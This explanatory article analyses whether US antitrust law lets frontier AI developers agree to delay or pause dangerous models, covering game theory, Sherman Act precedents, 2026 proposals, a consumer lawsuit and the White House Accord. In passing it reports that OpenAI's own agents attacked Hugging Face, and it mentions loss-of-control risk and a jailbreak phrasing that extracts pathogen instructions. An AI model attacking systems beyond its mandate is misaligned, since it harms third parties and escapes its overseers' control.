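# Antitrust immunity for AI developers that agree to hold back dangerous models

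## What is antitrust immunity, and why do some AI developers want it?

Antitrust law, which most of the world calls competition law, prohibits agreements and conduct that restrict competition. Antitrust immunity exempts specified conduct from that law, so that neither a public prosecutor nor a private plaintiff can win an antitrust case over it. The US Congress has granted some form of immunity to farmers' cooperatives, state-regulated insurers and ocean shipping lines. In 2026 some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, began asking for something similar. They want to agree among themselves to withhold, delay or limit a model that looks dangerous. Because they compete for customers, such an agreement would be a joint restraint, and good intentions alone would not make it lawful.

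Suppose four frontier developers sign such an agreement about biological weapons. Each will run the same test on every new model to measure how much it helps someone trying to make such a weapon. If a model scores above a stated level, its developer will not sell access to it or publish its weights until safeguards that all four have agreed on pass separate tests. (Weights are a model's learned numbers, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.) The agreement covers nothing else, so each developer still sets its own prices and may keep training and studying a withheld model in-house.

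Real proposals go further than the four developers' agreement, which delays only release. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a coordinated pause, in which developers agree to stop specified work when a model shows a dangerous capability. Under this scheme, proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops further work on it and notifies the others, who then stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developer has investigated the capability and the model meets set safety thresholds.

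### Why one developer gains little by holding back alone

If only one of the four developers keeps its model off the market, its customers can buy from the other three. That developer loses business, but the public is hardly any safer, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model.

An example with invented numbers shows the incentives. Suppose four developers can each release a dangerous model or hold it back. Releasing earns a developer 3 if its rivals also release and 8 if it has the market to itself. If any developer releases, all four lose 5 through lawsuits, lost trust and other effects of a disaster. If all four release, each ends up with 3 − 5 = −2. If all four hold back, each ends up with 0, which is better. But a developer whose rivals hold back can get 8 − 5 = 3 by releasing, and a developer whose rivals release loses 5 by holding back but only 2 by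 releasing. Each developer does better by releasing in either case, so all four release.

If the cost of a dangerous model rises to 10, a developer that releases first gets 8 − 10 = −2, so nobody wants to go first. But a developer that expects its rivals to release still does better by releasing too (−7 rather than −10), so fear alone can start the race. Promises that the developers can verify are enough to prevent this. If the cost is 5, the promises also need a penalty for breach, and any penalty above 3 is enough.

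Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors called the race to the bottom on safety "a collective action problem", in a passage quoted by Felstead. Everyone would be better off cooperating, but each believes it would gain by defecting. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, gives a fuller model of a race between two players. It varies the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty over whether there is a prize at all. Under some values, both players prefer to pause but each fears that the other will not. Under others, the leader pauses and the laggard races ahead, a risk the four developers face from any company that has not signed. As the winner's advantage grows, any agreement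 is rational under fewer conditions.

As evidence for the theory, Felstead cites the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. He argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. However, the labs may not have wanted a pause, which weakens this evidence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since given a reason for not wanting one at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from extra time, whereas current models would be worth studying.

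David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, denies that there is a problem for antitrust law to solve. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He added that they have selfish reasons to do so, including the risk of product-liability claims and customers' dislike of unpredictable models. In terms of the example above, he thinks that a dangerous model costs its own maker a lot and that rivals pose little threat.

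Recent events partly support Sacks. OpenAI paused some of its training after its own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). So developers do hold back alone for weeks, but Amodei wants "an extra year or two", and it is much harder to believe that one company would give its rivals that long. Sacks's own advice also raises the antitrust problem he dismisses. He told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build ...", and agreements between competitors are a main target of antitrust law.

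A developer that breaks an agreement by publishing a model's weights cannot undo the breach. A developer that sells access runs the model on its own computers, so if the model turns out to be dangerous, it can add filters, cut off a customer or withdraw the service. Once it has published the weights, other people have copies that nobody can recall. They can run the model without filters, retrain it to remove the safeguards and pass it on. If three of the developers hold back for a year and the fourth publishes in the eleventh month, the restraint has achieved only a delay. A later penalty does not bring the weights back, so an agreement has to work before release. This means that the developers must tell each other about test results and check each other's compliance in advance.

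The legal trouble arises because, as Felstead observes, the features that would make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification, and consequences for defection) also prove an agreement among competitors.

### What antitrust law forbids, and who enforces it

The main US antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would prohibit many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court has long limited it to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a developer that decides on its own to hold back a model does not violate it.

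Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, because experience shows that these almost always harm competition. Holland & Knight list price-fixing, bid-rigging, the division of markets and restrictions on output. If four cement makers agreed to shut one kiln each, a court would find against them without considering whether the closures had reduced air pollution. Under the rule of reason, which governs most other agreements, the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm. The defendants may then show a benefit, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved it with less restriction. It is uncertain which method a court would use for the four AI developers, and whether it would count safety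 as a benefit at all.

Several parties can bring the case. The Justice Department can sue for a court order to end the agreement, and only it can prosecute a Sherman Act violation as a crime. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. A court can raise the fine to twice the gain or loss from the offence. In practice, the department reserves criminal charges for clear per se offences such as price-fixing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has only civil powers. It enforces a separate statute against unfair methods of competition. That statute also covers any conduct that violates Section 1.

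State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and under their own states' antitrust statutes, even when the federal agencies have decided not to act. Customers and any other private parties whose business or property the agreement has injured can sue for treble damages, which are three times their proven loss. If a jury put the loss to customers at $200 million, the four developers would owe $600 million plus the plaintiffs' legal costs. The plaintiffs could collect all the damages from any one of the four, which would have no right to make the others contribute.

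Felstead thinks this prospect deters developers even if they would eventually win. A company's chief lawyer has to ask whether the company wants years of litigation over a product it has chosen not to sell.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and it expressly lists limits on production and technical development. It also allows an exemption for beneficial agreements that meet four conditions. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

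### Immunity, defences, safe harbors and promises

People use "immunity" loosely for several kinds of protection, which have different effects when somebody sues. For example, a business customer of the four developers might sue for treble damages, claiming that their agreement denied it a better model.

If the developers have full immunity, the judge dismisses an antitrust claim against them at the start. A federal immunity binds the Justice Department, the FTC and private plaintiffs. It also binds the states if Congress has displaced state antitrust laws as well as federal ones.

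An affirmative defence is one that the accused company must plead and prove. It binds the court only after the developers show that they met every condition. Until then, the customer's suit goes forward, and the developers may have to hand over internal documents and pay lawyers.

A safe harbor is a set of conditions under which conduct is lawful or, in weaker versions, under which an agency will not bring a case. Conditions that Congress writes into a statute bind every court, while those in an agency's guidelines guide only that agency's decisions. A customer can still sue over conduct that meets the agency's conditions.

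An agency's promise not to prosecute binds at most that agency. Customers and state attorneys general can still sue.

The word "waiver" has dominated the debate in 2026, but somebody who asks for an antitrust waiver could mean any of the four items in this list.

### The requests of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark and by Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. The essay was about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human help. Clark and Favaro thought this could raise the risk of people losing control of the technology. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes their wish for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier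 AI development". On CNN that week, Clark compared the industry to a car in which he could find an accelerator but no brake (Quartz, 2026).

In the essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". It had in mind several well-resourced labs in several countries stopping under the same conditions, each able to check that the others had stopped. It said a pause by one company would only change who was in front. In an article that followed on 29 June, Felstead warned that even if the verification problem were solved, Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against signing such an agreement.

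In late July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks", a line highlighted by the blogger Reece (2026). This is a modest request, and it doesn't commit anyone to a particular legal change.

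Amodei echoed the letter's title on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". AI was now speeding up AI development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. These two developments had convinced him that the industry must slow down, though he did not want to halt training. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate with each other, and that their governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to having the evaluators.

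Amodei's antitrust request is a very short part of his proposal for coordination between companies. He wants them to set common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He writes that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". A footnote, which Holland & Knight quote, describes that support as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". A waiver is therefore one option, and the other is for officials to mediate between the companies. In the quoted words, Amodei does not name a statute or agency, or say whether a waiver would stop suits by states and private plaintiffs.

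Commentators differ in how they describe what the waiver would allow. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* calls it "narrow" and says it is for coordinating on safety measures. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) says it would let rival labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, while The New Indian Express says it would let them agree on such limits. Permission to talk would not be enough for the four developers in the example, because they need to bind themselves. Amodei has broader limits in mind than they do. Holland & Knight report that he would consider limits on the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, all of which restrain development long before there is a product to release.

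Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company under its newer name) and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The allegation is unproven, and several executives praising the same essay does not amount to a contract. But the suit shows that private plaintiffs will sue over little more than public statements, and they could have done so even if federal officials had chosen not to act against the companies.

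Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned the request for antitrust immunity, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether cooperation on AI safety needs special protection, or whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety work from collusion.

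Amodei never argued for a waiver alone. In his September essay, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", since it also covers those that would not cooperate voluntarily. Mynavi News reports that in a second part, published on 30 November, he called a halt or pause impractical and undesirable and set out five principles for legislation. One of them would let public authorities block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, when the risk to society is unacceptable. Developers that held back a model under such an order would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with their rivals, and Felstead expects that this would remove most of the antitrust problem.

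## Would an agreement not to release a model break US antitrust law?

The four developers' agreement would probably break US antitrust law as it stands. It is an agreement between competitors that keeps products off the market, and in 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected public safety as a reason for limiting competition. No court has yet ruled on such an agreement between AI developers, and they have some good arguments. But to win, they would have to persuade a judge that their case differs from the 1978 precedent, which fits it closely.

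### Agreement or separate decisions?

A plaintiff could prove the agreement by producing the contract that the four developers signed. Section 1 does not cover a developer's independent decision to withhold dangerous models, even if the developer announces the policy and hopes that its rivals will copy it.

All four could also reach that decision separately. When a market has only a few sellers, each watches the others and may match what they do. The Supreme Court has described this behaviour, known as conscious parallelism, as "not in itself unlawful". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Court rejected the complaint because the customers had alleged little more than parallel conduct, and each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. Felstead (2025) relies on this case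 in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* to argue that a truly voluntary pause is unlikely to count as an agreement.

To infer an agreement from parallel conduct, a court needs further evidence, which lawyers call plus factors, such as messages between the rivals or behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone. The court may not need much of it. In the 1930s a Texas cinema chain called Interstate Circuit sent eight film distributors the same letter, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed their films later. Every copy named all eight distributors, so each knew that the others had received the request. Each also stood to lose business if it complied alone. The distributors largely did as the chain asked, and nobody produced a message from one distributor to another. In 1939 the Supreme Court held that this was enough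 to prove a conspiracy.

AI developers' public statements already provide some evidence of this kind. The consumers who sued in September subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent every paying user in the country. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within a day. They also cite the July open letter, whose signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement helps explain why developers need immunity, but it also suggests that if they all slowed down at once, they would not have decided to do so independently. The companies can reply that each has its own reasons for caution, and that OpenAI paused some training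 alone after the attack on Hugging Face.

It is less clear what the companies allegedly agreed to do. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* summarises the claim as "publicly agreeing" to slow down. But in the reply quoted by The Korea Times, Altman welcomes federal safety requirements and mentions no model, limit or date. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself for safety, and that all of them may ask Congress for an exemption.

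So far the parties have fought over procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate it from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

A conditional promise falls between a separate decision and an agreement. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. This resembles an offer, which is not a contract unless someone accepts it. But if three rivals then stopped work and let Anthropic check that they had, a court could treat their conduct as acceptance.

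OpenAI's charter contains an older example. The company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a bare promise to stop competing could be unilateral. The promise to assist is harder to call unilateral, since the other project would presumably have to consent, and OpenAI says it will settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". Felstead doubts that the clause will ever take effect, because OpenAI has not defined which projects qualify or when they are close enough.

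### Would the agreement restrict output?

Felstead defines an output restriction as an agreement between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of a product. The four developers' agreement fits this definition, because under it a developer withholds a model it might otherwise have sold. The developers could object that total sales may not fall, because customers can still buy as much access to older models as they want.

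The U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla* (1984), a case about college football, shows why this objection is weak. The defendant, the National Collegiate Athletic Association, regulates American college sport and had worried since 1951 that people would watch football on television instead of buying tickets. Its plan for the 1982 to 1985 seasons capped the number of televised games and allowed each college at most six appearances in two years. When a group of colleges with large football programmes signed a more generous contract with another network, the association threatened to punish the football and other sports teams of any college that took part. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued.

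The Court held by seven votes to two that the plan violated Section 1. It relied on the trial judge's findings that colleges would have televised many more games without the plan, and that the cap raised the price networks paid. The judge had also found that other programmes were a poor substitute for live college football. A customer who wants the newest model could similarly argue that last year's is a poor substitute. The association also argued that it had no market power, meaning the power to raise prices without losing its customers to others, but the Court said that this does not excuse a naked restriction on price or output. The four developers therefore could not escape liability just by pointing to competitors outside the agreement. Good intentions would not be enough either, because the Court presumed that the association meant well and said that good motives do not make an anticompetitive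 practice lawful.

Unlike the football plan, the developers' agreement sets no cap, which helps their case. Each developer can release as many models as pass the test. An agreement to pause training lacks this advantage, and it affects products that nobody has yet built or tested. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the federal agencies in 2026 that they should ask whether a collaboration harms consumers by helping companies restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. Under that approach, delaying a release poses an output problem, and pausing training poses an innovation problem as well. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* makes a similar distinction, saying that a court would view a collective promise to slow development very differently from a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

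### Per se rule or rule of reason?

In *NCAA*, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to agreements on output, which would leave AI developers unable to offer any justification. The Court nevertheless used the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on rules. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Affirmance* had argued that the NCAA's television plan was not illegal per se but failed under the rule of reason. AI developers cannot easily use the same exception, since they already build and sell models without agreeing on anything.

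Felstead also suggests that courts may avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, and an agreement to withhold dangerous AI models is new to them. But in *NCAA*, the case he cites for this, the Supreme Court said that inexperience was not the reason for its decision. It added in a footnote that agreements limiting price or output are so likely to harm competition that courts can generally condemn them without studying the particular industry.

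The developers would do better to show that their promise is an ancillary restraint, meaning one that supports a larger lawful project. The doctrine goes back to *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, an English case of 1711 in which a man who sold his bakery promised not to compete with the buyer. The court upheld the promise because it was limited in time and area and made bakeries easier to sell. If two bakers had made the same promise to each other without the sale of a bakery, it would have been a naked restraint, whose only purpose was to reduce competition.

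The four developers would therefore need a real joint project, such as a laboratory that designs the biological-weapons test and builds the safeguards. They would also have to explain why the laboratory needs a promise not to release. However, in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and Felstead's account of the exercise doesn't mention a promise by either company to withhold a model. So rivals can test together without restricting release. The developers' best answer is that this exercise covered only models already on sale. A developer might refuse to share a dangerous finding about an unreleased model if its rivals could use the news to rush out their own models, and a mutual promise to hold back would remove that fear. This is plausible, but the developers would need evidence for it.

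Courts have applied the per se rule to sympathetic defendants. *The Legacy Justice Stevens Left on Antitrust* (2019) recounts a case in which lawyers agreed to stop representing clients until they received a raise, and the Supreme Court called their boycott a naked restraint. In another case, the Court applied the per se rule to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, although a maximum sounds good for patients. But both groups were agreeing about their own pay, while the four developers would be giving up revenue, so a judge might be reluctant to condemn them without hearing their justification. Courts also have an intermediate method, the quick look, for agreements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. The defendants then have to justify themselves straight away, without a full study of the market.

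State attorneys general can bring their own antitrust cases. According to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, they support applying the rule of reason to collaborations that are necessary for a purpose that helps competition and are not solely naked restraints. They oppose special exceptions for particular industries. A joint testing laboratory might satisfy them, but a bare promise to hold back a model probably would not.

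### Does safety count as a justification?

Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to deal with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's 69,000 members designed things such as bridges, factories and office buildings. Its code of ethics prohibited them from telling a client their prices until the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. When the government sued in 1972, the Society admitted that it had the rule, but argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and inferior work, which would endanger the public. The trial judge made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that he did not need to.

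Under the rule of reason, the Court explained, a judge considers only how an agreement affects competition. Congress has decided that competition is the best way to get quality and safety as well as low prices, so defendants cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. The Court called the Society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It recognised that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can harm "the public at large", but said that an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that believes it needs different rules should ask Congress for an exemption.

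The four developers would make much the same argument as the engineers. They want to hold back together because competition would otherwise push each of them to release. In the engineers' case, the Supreme Court treated this kind of explanation as confirming that the agreement was meant to limit competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to AI developers, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But the Court had already considered harm to the public at large in that case, so the developers would have to rely on the scale of the danger.

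The developers could also point out that the engineers' rule kept fees high and covered both simple and complicated projects, whereas their agreement leaves prices alone and covers a single hazard. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would have left open whether courts could ever count benefits other than competition when they judge a profession's rules. He still voted against the engineers' society because its rule was far too broad. His view might help a narrow agreement, but five of the eight justices who took part joined the stricter opinion.

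The developers would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition, as safety standards can. When manufacturers agree on a standard for electrical wiring, they implicitly agree not to sell certain products, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Most lower courts nevertheless judge such standards under the rule of reason, because a standard based on objective expert judgement can help buyers and sellers. The Supreme Court cautioned that the procedure must prevent companies with a stake in the result from biasing it, and that competitors who jointly enforce a standard face closer scrutiny than those who merely agree on one. In that case, steel producers had packed a meeting with new voters to keep plastic wiring conduit out of an electrical code. The four developers' test resembles a safety standard, but they wrote it themselves and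 bind each other to obey it.

The engineers' case contains some support for safety measures. In a footnote, the Supreme Court noted that courts had upheld marketing restrictions related to a product's safety, provided the restrictions had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to the seller's aim of protecting the public from harm or itself from lawsuits. The Court cited a case in which a maker of hair products had stopped a wholesaler from selling its professional lines to the general public. A developer could rely on this footnote if it required companies that resell its model to keep the safety filters on, but the footnote is much less useful to four rivals who restrict one another.

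The argument that a shared safeguard creates a better product is more promising. In *NCAA*, the Supreme Court accepted that some rules between competitors do this. College football was popular partly because the players attended class and were not paid. A college that adopted such rules alone might soon have lost on the field, so only a mutual agreement could preserve the product. The developers can likewise argue that customers want models that have passed a credible test, and that a developer that delays alone will lose to rivals that do not.

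However, the football rules made the product more attractive to the people who paid for it. Most customers of an AI company are not trying to make a biological weapon, and withholding a rival's model does not improve the service they buy. If customers care about safety, a single developer can win their business by offering it, which is how the Court assumed markets work in the engineers' case. The agreement would mainly benefit possible victims of an attack. That benefit is real, but to rely on it the developers would have to raise the defence that the Court rejected in 1978.

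They could try to connect it to the market by arguing that one disaster would frighten customers away from every AI company. The appeals court in the football case rejected a similar argument, that competition would destroy the market, as inconsistent with the Sherman Act.

The agreement would therefore probably fail under the rule of reason too, unless the developers narrowed it. They could agree to use a common test and publish every result before release, while each decided for itself what to sell. Customers would then know more, and competition on safety might increase. In the engineers' case, the Supreme Court similarly left the Society free to seek approval for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. But under the developers' narrower agreement, a developer could publish a terrible result and release the model anyway.

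### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Under the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, developers would stop work on the dangerous model and similar ones, and hold back related research. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and Felstead assessed each under US law.

In the voluntary version, developers make no commitment and pause only because of public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this, since there is no agreement.

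The developers could instead sign a contract with each other to hire an outside body to run the tests, notify each other of failures and stop the work specified in the contract. He sees a considerable risk that a court would apply the per se rule to such a contract. The four developers in the running example have chosen this form, but their agreement is milder because it affects only release, and a failed test restricts only the developer whose model failed. In Alaga and Schuett's version, one company's failure also stops work at its competitors, even if their own models have not failed.

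Developers could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. Felstead considers this more defensible. If the auditor is independent and has no discretion over the results, the developers have at least a respectable argument for the rule of reason. But if one company fails the audit, the others are still restricted, so the arrangement can work like a direct agreement, and separate contracts may not conceal this. The film distributors in the 1930s also dealt separately with one cinema chain, and they lost because each knew what the chain had asked of the others.

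Felstead sees no violation in the last version, a pause that the law requires.

### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

The notices, checks and penalties that make a pause effective each help a plaintiff in a different way. A company acting alone would normally keep an unreleased model's abilities secret from its rivals, so notifying them suggests that it is coordinating with them. The notice may itself be a violation. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department has argued that sharing information can be enough to violate Section 1, even if the companies have no agreement on prices and share only aggregated data.

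Verification also raises suspicion of an agreement, because a company has little reason to open its training records to a competitor unless it has promised that competitor something. Penalties are the clearest evidence of one. When the University of Pennsylvania announced in 1951 that it would televise all its home games, the National Collegiate Athletic Association declared it a member in bad standing. Four colleges refused to play there, and Pennsylvania gave in. In the later lawsuit, the trial judge compared the association to a "classic cartel", partly because it could punish members that exceeded their quotas.

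Leaving penalties out of the contract might not solve the antitrust problem. The engineers' society said it had never enforced its ban on competitive bidding, but the trial judge found that the society and its members had policed the ban by contacting other members and their clients.

Developers could try to get some of the same benefits without an agreement. Each could publish its own release policy, admit independent evaluators and let them report publicly. Holland & Knight points out that embedded evaluators do not require competitors to coordinate. Rivals could read the reports and decide for themselves. They would have to avoid private discussions about when to pause, because those would help a plaintiff show that the decisions were not independent.

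Whether this would be enough depends on how much a developer loses by releasing a dangerous model. If the loss is as high as 10 in the earlier numerical example, public reports might sustain a pause without an agreement. If it is only 5, the developers also need a penalty, which they could not set among themselves without an agreement.

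## Can federal officials give enough assurance without a new law?

Officials at the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can reassure developers that want to test models together or warn each other about threats. They can do much less for the four developers' agreement to delay release, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue over it. Even a promise from the President would not prevent those lawsuits, because it would not have the force of a statute.

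### Why official approval is not immunity

In the 1930s small American refiners often had surplus gasoline that they had to sell cheaply. The large oil companies divided these refiners among themselves and bought up the surplus, which kept a floor under gasoline prices in the Midwest. When the government prosecuted them, they offered to prove that federal petroleum officials had encouraged the buying and gone along with it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *U. S. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940) that the trial judge had been right to exclude this evidence.

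Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, companies could write a code of conduct for their industry, and the President's approval of the code protected them from antitrust law. The oil companies never obtained approval for their buying programmes. The Court said they would have had no immunity even if government employees had known about the programmes and "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because Congress had specified how to get immunity and no other method was valid. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, "virtual volunteers" would be making national policy in place of Congress and the officials it had chosen.

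Formal approval would not have helped for long either. The Act expired in June 1935, but the companies kept buying well into 1936. The Court treated their conspiracy as renewed each day it continued, so an earlier approval could not cover the later purchases. AI developers that relied on an official's approval would face the same danger if its legal basis lapsed during a pause.

The four developers could still argue that official encouragement shows the purpose of their agreement, if a court applied the rule of reason. The Court ignored the officials' encouragement because price-fixing is illegal per se, and it added that such evidence would have mattered only if courts judged price-fixing by its purpose and effect. However, this evidence would not give the developers immunity, and they would still have to overcome the engineers' case, in which the Court refused to accept safety as a reason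 for limiting competition.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of voluntary commitments. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company will monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each will also hire an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process. The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

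The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the Accord's text. In the quoted passages, the companies neither promise to delay a model nor mention antitrust law. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the Accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

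The Accord therefore gives the four developers no protection. The oil companies had a statute under which they might have sought approval, but no statute authorises the Accord. The Court's reasoning in 1940 depended on what Congress had authorised, so it should not matter that the President is giving approval rather than a petroleum official.

The regular meetings may even create an antitrust risk. A shared method of measuring biological danger would be an ordinary technical standard. But if four of the companies used a meeting to agree on a score above which none of them would release a model, that would be a joint restraint, and a plaintiff could identify when and where they made it. The companies' best reply would be to quote the Accord's opening words, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which describe separate decisions rather than an agreement.

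### Asking the Justice Department in advance

Companies that want a more formal answer can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a business review letter. They describe in writing what they plan to do and supply any documents the Division requests. The Division may then state whether it intends to sue, or it may decline to take a position. It considers only proposed conduct, so the four developers would have to ask before their agreement took effect. The FTC gives advisory opinions in a similar way.

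A favourable letter describes only the Division's present intention, and the Division keeps the right to sue if the conduct later harms competition. But according to its rules, the Division has never brought criminal charges after sending a favourable letter to a company that had fully disclosed its plans. That record would reassure executives who fear prison, though criminal charges are not the most likely threat to a safety agreement.

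The Division could send such a letter about a delay in release, since prosecutors may choose which cases to bring. But its lawyers would struggle to justify the letter, because they would have to explain why they were tolerating a loss of competition for the sake of safety, despite the engineers' case. An antitrust expert on a panel that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November called this kind of balancing "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". The expert also feared that if safety could justify a restriction, companies would soon cite other social goals.

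Even a favourable letter would leave the developers open to lawsuits from other plaintiffs, such as the consumers who sued in September. A letter might help the developers in court because, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, judges can treat an agency's view as persuasive. But it might also help the plaintiffs, because the Division normally makes requests public, including the developers' own description of the agreement.

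Speed also matters, because if the Division took six months to review a plan for delaying a model, the developer would have to either release the model or hold it back alone in the meantime. Another member of the Chamber's panel wanted "prompt (!)" answers from the agencies, and a third wanted more confidence that today's agencies would do the job well.

### Guidance on sharing threats

Officials can also publish general guidance. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, the agencies meant technical material, such as the signature that identifies an attack and the measures that stop it, rather than prices, costs, customers or strategic plans.

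The reasoning applies well to some of what AI developers want to tell each other. Suppose one of the four finds a way of phrasing questions that gets past a model's safeguards and extracts instructions for growing a pathogen. If it warns the other three, they can block the same trick without learning anything about its business. Such a warning closely resembles one about malicious software.

The notices that the four developers' agreement requires are different because a developer that reports a failed test tells its rivals what its unreleased model can do and that they will not have to compete with it for some time. Mondaq considers discussion of capabilities and release timing more competitively sensitive and doubts that the 2014 statement settles how the law treats it. The statement therefore does not cover the agreement to delay release, and it may not cover all of the notices.

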